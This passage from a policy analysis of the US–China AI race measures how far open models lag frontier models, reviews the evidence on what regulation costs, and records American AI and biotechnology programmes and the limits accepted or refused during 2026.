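Voters are also less united on rules that would bind a rival as well as their own country. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

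## Measurements: how long a lead lasts and what rules cost

Arguments for setting rules aside in a technology race rely on two factual claims: that a lead lasts long enough to be worth having, and that rules shorten it. Nobody could check either claim for nanotechnology, since in 2008 analysts could not say with authority which country led. Several groups now regularly measure how far apart AI models are. Evidence on the burden rules impose comes mostly from other fields.

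### Turning test scores into months

To express a lead in months, researchers give many models the same tests, combine the results into one score, and find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. For each one, he counted the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high to the release of the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days earlier.

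The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model, and it reached 93 days on 3 December. It will drop again when somebody releases one. The size of a gap quoted in months therefore depends on the date chosen, and here the choice changes the figure by almost half.

Two models also rarely have the same score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways round this: measuring back to the leading model just above the follower, measuring back to the one just below, or comparing smooth curves fitted to both sides. The choice can change the measured lag by months. In scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. That put it five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5, but more than eight months behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 150.0.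 Raschka measures to the model above, so his figures are on the short side.

Percentage gaps are even less reliable. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model. On another index from the same testing firm, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi was 28% below. A lead measured in months depends much less on how a test's designers space out the points.

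### The distance between American and Chinese models

The best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, so the lag of open models is a fair guide to China's lag, though the two are not identical. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly three months more than Kimi.

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a slightly larger gap than the three months Epoch AI reported in October 2025. On cybersecurity tests, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) finds a wider gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's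 AI Security Institute puts the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, got a similar overall figure from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer called its report partly advocacy. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

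| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
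| The same | Open and closed models, secret tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |

The difference between public and secret tests is probably the most informative. A developer can train a model on questions like the public ones, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are likely to measure real ability better. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar adjustment by judgement, guessing that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was about six months behind, although Raschka's method gives 95 days.

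It is not clear that the gap is closing. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 and 64 for the two Kimi models in 2026. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such forecasts have a poor record, however. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, from June 2026, arrived at its date by extrapolation, but on that date Raschka found a 93-day gap.

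Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months, after American officials tightened the rules on Chinese firms renting advanced chips through data centres elsewhere in Asia and American labs made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", which seems the best short description of the record. Each American advance has stayed exclusive for only some months, but new advances have kept the United States ahead on Epoch's index.

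### Published, deployed and military capability

All these figures compare public models, but labs have stronger ones in-house. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports OpenAI figures that put its next internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public one. Chinese labs presumably hold models back too, but nobody has published comparable figures for them, so the gap between internal models could be larger or smaller than the gap between public ones.

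Building a strong model is also easier than running it for many users. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it needs at least 64 specialised AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points lower than the best open model overall. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, a Google DeepMind employee says a small lab can cut the computing power needed to make a frontier model even if it cannot afford to serve one. Under American limits on chip sales, China could therefore match a model but run fewer copies of it. The number of copies could matter as much as quality for work that can be divided among them, such as searching software for flaws.

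Figures on use point the other way. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open, and seven of those were Chinese. Between May and September 2025, though, closed providers took 96% of the money spent there. Price is a large part of the open models' appeal. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report, describes tests in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives at $2–3 per attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81% at $17–46 per attempt. An attacker on a fixed budget might well prefer the DeepSeek model despite its lower score.

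Armies often need years to connect a model to secure networks, supply it with their own data, train people to use it and decide what it may do, so a three-month lead in published models may never reach a military unit. But a force with early access to a lab's unreleased model could be further ahead than any public table shows. Treating test scores as a measure of military strength would repeat the mistake behind the missile gap.

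### What environmental and privacy rules cost

Economists have studied environmental rules the most, because countries tightened them at different times. In a 1995 article, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-made rules can spur innovation, an idea now called the Porter hypothesis. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a rule that makes a factory examine its waste can lead it to a cheaper process. Porter and van der Linde thought the savings could cover part of the cost of complying, or even exceed it. The design of the rule matters a great deal, because engineers have more room to innovate when a rule sets a target and leaves the method open than when it prescribes equipment.

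The hypothesis has a weak version, in which rules cause some innovation, and a strong version, in which the regulated firm ends up better off. The evidence that Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) favours the weak version. Countries that moved first with strict rules saw short-run harm to trade, jobs, productivity and their ability to attract factories, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy, but these effects were small next to other trends. The rules led to more invention in clean technology, but so far the gains had not outweighed the costs to the regulated firms.

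This is reassuring about steel or cement, where an industry can absorb a small extra cost for decades, but it is weaker evidence about a contest in which the whole lead may be three months.

The contrary evidence comes from a field closer to AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. The loss matters even though many apps have hardly any users, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. Janssen's team estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

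Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology start-ups with American ones in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These were early results, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The study was not designed to estimate the value of the privacy that people gained.

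### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses such evidence in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to criticise what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He argues that this belief rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that rules are burdensome enough to matter in the race, and that being first brings more security than the lack of rules takes away.

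Abiri's evidence on how long a lead lasts comes mainly from a ranking in which users choose between two models' answers. In that ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed".

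The gap has not closed when measured in months. Abiri is right that rivals soon match any advance, so a country that drops a rule to gain an advance should not expect to keep it to itself. But a country can stay a few months ahead for years, which his percentages don't show. The American lead is also weak evidence of the benefits of light rules. Chinese developers have faced compulsory security assessments since 2023, but they have also had far fewer advanced chips, which is probably the larger handicap.

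**Burdensome rules.** Some of Abiri's evidence here is weaker than he suggests. He reports that a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision shortened authorisation by 40%. The comparison is with the regulator's ordinary procedure, so it shows only that one kind of oversight was faster than another. IBM's finding that data standards cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58% is self-reported. He also presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI rules, but the survey was about digital assets.

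His argument that much of the delay from rules depends on their design and staffing is better supported. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug was 26.6 months before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. But 9.9 months is still longer than most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI, and it excludes the years of trials before the review.

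Abiri's own example from AI also shows that rules can delay a release by months. Regulators held back Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months while they completed its security assessment. Later applicants had an easier time, and eleven companies had approval within a month of the 2023 rules taking effect. This kind of review delays release, but the lab can keep working on its next model during it.

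A rule that slows research itself is different because the delay builds up over time. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and a rule slows its work by 5%. It would lose about 0.6 months a year, so its lead would last five years. If the rule slowed its work by 20%, the lead would last 15 months. Both figures assume the follower doesn't slow down. A follower that learns partly by distillation would slow down too, so the leader would lose less.

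Abiri also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, and restrictive immigration and labour rules. This plausibly explains why Europe trails, but not why deals and new apps fell after May 2018, since all those handicaps existed before then.

Abiri argues that a country which races without safeguards gives its adversaries the same dangerous abilities a few months later. Measurements offer some support for this. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model that Barry placed six to seven months behind, turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that restricting the strongest American models matters little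 once open ones have caught up.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, to 13 large American companies. A paper summarised by Mediafax found that these companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms. Anthropic had picked the companies, and the gain shrinks to about 40% against 26 large firms from outside China. Even the smaller gain suggests that a lead of a few months is valuable to defenders. But the 13 companies had that lead because Anthropic limited who could use the model, which is a voluntary governance constraint.

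### If progress compounds

Abiri's case is weakest if AI speeds up AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he cites, thinks that a system able to improve itself could give its owner a very large advantage. A lead of the same number of months would then give a growing advantage. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Chinese models, which he thinks are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

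Suppose that some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles at a steady rate, and that the leader is three months ahead. The leader's advantage is then 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time:

| Time for ability to double | Advantage with a three-month lead | Advantage if a rule costs the leader one month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
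| 3 months | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4 times |
| Half a month | 64 times | 16 times |

A one-month delay hardly matters if the doubling time is 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates for closed models, but it halves the leader's advantage if the doubling time is one month. Someone who expects the doubling time to shorten that much can consistently accept a testing rule today and oppose it in a few years.

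Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that obeyed them. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this poorly because the Soviet Union secretly broke it. His better example is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had voluntarily paused some experiments on combining DNA agreed to resume them under graded safety precautions. The field then flourished, but the scientists were not trying to stay three months ahead of a hostile state.

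A large advantage in ability would also be decisive only if the leader used it before the follower caught up, for example to disable the rival's weapons or data centres. The leader would have to do this with a system that nobody had studied for more than a few weeks. Faster progress leaves less time for testing, and a developer can test without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasts. A leader that is 93 days ahead could use 30 of them for testing and still be two months in front, but it would be overtaken if it waited six months, as Baidu did.

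## Case record: US programmes for AI and biotechnology aimed at China

American officials have to decide how much of a short lead to use for testing, and they do so in programmes they justify by competition with China. Two of these are convergence programmes in substance. A congressional commission published a plan for biotechnology in April 2025, and President Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November to speed up science with AI. Both belong to a wider argument about AI policy, in which people have cited China in support of opposite measures.

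### The biotechnology commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the defence authorisation act for 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* lists its members as four legislators, two from each party, and seven industry leaders, academics and former defence and intelligence officials.

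The commissioners' claim about China is in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). The chair, Senator Todd Young, and the vice chair, Michelle Rozo, write that about a year earlier they thought the United States was still ahead. They now believe it is "falling behind in key areas of emerging biotechnology". The executive summary is more cautious, warning that the country risks falling behind unless it acts within three years. The commissioners also note that the United States still has more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country. Their figures for China's rise include these:

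| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology | 13% (2010) | 60% (2023) |
| American share of the same papers | 45% (2010) | 7% (2023) |
| Share of new clinical trials that Chinese companies launched | 3% (2013) | 28% (2023) |
| Deals in which Chinese companies licensed their inventions to others | 15 (2019) | 33 (2023) |

This is a much larger shift than nanotechnology officials could cite in 2008, when the United States still led by most measures. But cited papers are a poor guide to products, and the buyer in a licensing deal gets a medicine it did not have to invent.

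The evidence on dependence is more worrying. In an industry survey, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on the Chinese manufacturer WuXi AppTec or other contractors in China for at least part of their production. Companies estimated that replacing WuXi would take at least eight years. The commissioners fear that China would cut off American access to medicines, as it did in late 2024 with gallium and germanium, which chip makers need. New factories would reduce this danger even if China led in research.

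The commissioners also expect a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and write that if China reaches it first, the United States will never catch up. Their own examples suggest that a country that falls behind can catch up. They describe how the United States fell behind in military aviation before the First World War and dominated the air in the Second, and how China rose from far behind in biotechnology in about 20 years.

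The plan is a convergence programme because it depends on AI and biotechnology speeding each other up. Researchers worked out the protein structures in the Protein Data Bank mostly one at a time, over decades. Google DeepMind used these structures to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of other proteins. Scientists can use the predictions to design medicines, and automated laboratories can test the designs and produce data for the next model. The commissioners want the Energy Department to give researchers a single point of access to high-quality biological data. They also expect biology to help computing, for example by storing data in DNA.

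The commissioners treat human enhancement, the great promise of the 2002 NBIC report, as a threat. They imagine Chinese soldiers with edited genes and brains linked to computers. They offer thin evidence, saying that the Chinese government has backed research into the genetics of intelligence and that a Chinese scientist produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. China imprisoned him, though he has since returned to laboratory work.

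The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) asks for at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment. That is $3 billion a year, about twice the National Nanotechnology Initiative's request for 2026. The commission also wants a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, much like the one for nanotechnology. Four members of Congress responded with a National Biotechnology Initiative Act, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Congress Calls for $15 Bn in US Gov't Funding* (2025). Industry was receptive, and commissioners presented their case alongside the head of its main trade body, according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025).

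### Which biotechnology rules were to go

More than 15 federal offices help regulate biotechnology, and the commissioners found that companies often could not tell which one was responsible for a product. Agencies passed the developers of one genetically engineered mosquito back and forth for nearly ten years, while the developers of similar mosquitoes made without genetic engineering got approval in five years. A company that wanted to sell a non-browning pear would probably face the same long review as the makers of non-browning apples, even if the trait were identical.

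The commission wants Congress to let regulators exempt from review, or review faster, products that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding and products that closely resemble ones already reviewed. Regulators would then concentrate on new kinds of products. The new White House office would set out how each type of product can reach the market and run short trials of new testing methods. These changes would loosen pre-market review, but the commissioners also say the agencies have too few staff.

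The case for these changes hardly depends on China. The Department of Agriculture adopted similar exemptions in 2020, two years before the commission existed, and a federal court struck them down in 2024. The commissioners warn in their chapter on regulation that companies are moving to countries with simpler rules, but they mean several countries rather than a single adversary.

The commissioners want more rules where China is the target. They would bar companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers, make public companies disclose where they depend on a single supplier in a hostile country, and restrict American investment in some Chinese biotechnology. Congress put a version of the supplier ban into the defence authorisation act of December 2025. The commissioners also propose ethical principles for military use and would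 work with China on laboratory safety "where prudent".

Other government decisions suggest that fear of China had limited influence. After the commission finished its work in 2024, the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research money and pushed a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff out of government, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). Fewer reviewers mean longer queues, which the commissioners had named as one of the four main problems with American regulation.

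### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), starts from the premise that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He compares the mission with the Manhattan Project. He does not name China or any other rival.

The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Scientists would train models on the data, AI agents would propose hypotheses and plan experiments, and automated laboratories would carry some of them out. The results could then improve the models. The order sets a 270-day deadline for demonstrating this on at least one problem. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost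 Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

The programme's fields include biotechnology, advanced manufacturing, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. AI is supposed to speed up work in all of them, and better chips and more energy would speed up AI. These links make it a convergence programme, although it leaves out cognitive science and officials do not use the term.

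The order brings in national laboratories, universities and businesses, and in December the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. These companies had good reasons to join whatever they thought of China, since the mission offers them scientific data, expert partners and a large customer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides the mission's general leadership. He used to be a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

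The order itself provides no money, and it repeatedly makes agencies' work "subject to available appropriations". Like the early NNI, the mission mostly coordinates work that agencies already fund, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project fits its ambition better than its budget.

In this order, Trump added security requirements, including vetting for outside users and compliance with export controls, and removed no safety rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, technology companies were expecting a different order limiting state regulation of AI.

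### From the first executive orders to the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, which had required companies to report basic safety information to the government. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close in ability to the best American ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that R1 proved the president right. But R1 can hardly have been Trump's reason, because the Republican Party's 2024 platform had already promised to revoke the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

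Trump issued a second order a few days later that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to review rules that stood in the way. The government then asked the public what an AI action plan should contain. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes two replies from March 2025, in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google wrote of a global competition that policy would decide. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission. OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data.

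The White House published the plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Its first sentence, according to Arbel and Tokson, says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Yet the plan mentions China only twice, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank that wanted more about Beijing's political aims. The companies had talked about China far more than the government did.

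The plan calls for less regulation, faster building of AI infrastructure and more government use of AI, especially by the military. It also calls for deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal guidelines on AI risk. The guidelines are voluntary, so the deletions would not speed up any American company much, and they fit Trump's domestic politics better than they fit competition with China.

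### The fight over state laws

Opponents of state AI rules had already used the race argument in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it judged models by their size and not by how people used them.

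In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said differing state laws would slow the country down. Senators from both parties also warned about China, including Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell at a hearing that month. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

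On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many senators wanted to keep state protections, such as those for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. This is strong evidence that fear of China, even when both parties share it, does not determine which rules they will accept.

The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, again citing a race with adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute went on. In May 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) listed the conflict between federal and state law as one of three conflicts shaping the race with China.

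### Hegseth's memo on speed and alignment

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent senior Pentagon officials an AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) published. He ordered them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth does not define "alignment". Arbel and Tokson read it in the AI research sense of getting a system to do what people intend. In management it can also mean agreement among offices, but the first reading is more likely because the memo is about fielding AI models.

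Hegseth orders that the newest commercial models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth lists testing, certification and permission to run software on military networks among the obstacles. New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so a developer's safety policy could no longer forbid a military use that the law permits. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department was "blowing up these barriers".

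This is the best evidence in the American record for the constraint claim, because a senior official compared speed with safety in writing and chose speed. The fear is that of a country already ahead. Hegseth writes that the United States must build on its lead over unnamed adversaries, and he expects a race "for the foreseeable future", with no end point.

The memo does not show how far officers followed it, and statutory limits on testing and weapons still apply. Parts of it have nothing to do with rivals, such as Hegseth's ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'" and his statement that diversity programmes have no place in the department.

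### Is there a race?

Arbel and Tokson think nobody can win an open-ended race like Hegseth's. They argue that a lead in military AI would become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival, and that officials who speak of winning should say whether they mean this. They also think speeding up can help the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

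Some technologies spread to rivals slowly. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades because it depends on factories and practical know-how. AI models are easier to copy. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A hawk could use the same evidence to argue for tighter security, so it does not by itself support slowing down.

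Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned with Cave in 2018 about the effects of race rhetoric, and he went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He thinks the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it. He also thinks the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly among American companies.

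Published Chinese plans partly support him. In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which probably explains the date in OpenAI's warning. Since then, according to Transformer, it has concentrated on using AI across the economy. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Officials compare the technology to electricity and the steam engine. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require.

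Transformer's article is based on a paper that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's China policy. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, although with much less money than US companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

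Chinese leaders are nevertheless competing. President Xi Jinping told scientists in 2014 that China must not become a "technological vassal of other countries", which expresses a fear of falling behind. The government has treated biotechnology as a strategic industry since 2011. Published plans also cannot rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet work on biological weapons showed.

Chinese officials also have reasons to deny that there is a race. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused American critics of fear-mongering, according to an article in the state-run Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). A Chinese academic told the newspaper that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages. A country that is behind has an interest in that argument, and China refused the 1963 test ban while it was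 still trying to catch up.

### The case for fearing Chinese leadership

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most developed case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Current Affairs, which is critical of him, quotes him as writing that there is an "existential imperative" to prevent the Communist Party from taking the lead. In 2024 he proposed that democracies build AI quickly and limit rivals' access to chips. Under his proposal, authoritarian states could then share the benefits if they liberalised, or face a stronger military alliance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake.

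Others rely less on predictions about AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States and China want different kinds of world order, and that China takes the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. The biotechnology commissioners point out that Chinese authorities collected genetic data on millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. These are good reasons to worry about what the Chinese government would do with more powerful technology.

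The weaker part of the defenders' case is the claim that a lead would be large and lasting enough to give China control over other countries, and this is the claim Arbel and Tokson mostly attack. Someone could accept everything the commissioners say about Xinjiang and still agree with Arbel and Tokson that no one can win. The remaining disagreement is about AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson accept that such AI might produce a lasting lead, but they expect limits on hardware and energy to let others catch up.

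Some defenders support rules. Amodei has called for slower development, as long as the United States keeps its lead over China. He also wants strict limits on chip exports because he fears China, and those limits are rules that constrain American firms.

### Did rivalry cause these policies?

Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as Trump's. Two days before Biden's officials left office, Axios reported that every private conversation with them came back to China. Yet they required safety reports from AI companies, and Trump's officials dropped the requirement. Both administrations faced the same rival, so the difference must come mostly from something else, such as views on regulation or ties to different companies.

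People have also used the race to defend opposite policies. Transformer describes most of the cases below.

| Measure | Who defended it by the race with China | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips for China | Biden's officials, Anthropic | Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have less computing power |
| More chip sales abroad | Nvidia, David Sacks | Nvidia earns money from each sale |
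| More military spending on AI | Palantir, Scale AI | Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI one worth $249 million |
| Looser copyright rules | OpenAI | Cheaper training data |
| No safety-testing law in California | A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Lower costs for AI companies |
| No patchwork of state laws | The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | Fewer rules for Meta to follow |

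According to RealClearWorld's *The Real AI Race* (2025), Sacks argued that America wins when the world runs on its technology, and he used the race to justify chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that security experts in Washington were angry that the administration had also resumed selling one Nvidia chip to China. A government that saw itself in a desperate race would be unlikely to sell computing power to its rival.

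People who benefit from warning about China may be sincere, but there is some direct evidence of salesmanship. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that anything with the word China attached can get done.

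The Senate's vote on state laws shows that she exaggerates. Appeals to the threat from China seem to work best when they support something people in power already want. Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order, and regulators had tried to exempt familiar biotechnology products years before the commission raised its alarm. The memo on military AI is harder to explain this way, because Hegseth's main argument is the need for speed against an adversary. But he too was attacking procedures he regarded as bureaucratic leftovers.

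Officials who use the race argument for domestic reasons can still affect the rival country. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it fits the pattern of a security dilemma, in which hawks on each side make hawks on the other more persuasive.

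## Case record: limits accepted and refused during the AI race

The hardest cases for the constraint claim are limits that people who say they are in a race have imposed, offered or refused. There were many of these in AI in 2026. A limit is strong evidence against the claim if it binds someone, makes them give something up and applies whether or not the rival accepts it too. Of the limits below, only the withdrawal of two American models in June clearly meets all three conditions, and that was an unusual kind of rule.

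| Limit | Date in 2026 | Binding? | Cost to those who accept it | Depends on a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to new American models before release | 2 June | Not on paper | Up to 30 days' delay | No |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | Yes | 19 days without the models | No, though the target was foreign users |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | September | Only by the company's promise | Small | No |
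| Coordinated slowdown proposed by Anthropic's head | September | Not adopted | Possibly large | Yes, the United States must stay ahead of China |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | 25 September | No | Almost none | Yes, both take part |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | No | Small | No |
| Chinese legislation on AI | 3 November | Not yet | Unknown | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | 19 November | No, and unwritten | Small | Yes, both agreed |
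| Capability limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders | 30 November | Not adopted | Possibly large | Yes, other labs must agree |

### The June order and the withdrawn models

On 2 June Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes the procedure. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and set the threshold above which one counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. One clause rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence.

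Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The calls were private, so it is hard to say whether concern about China or about the companies' costs persuaded him.

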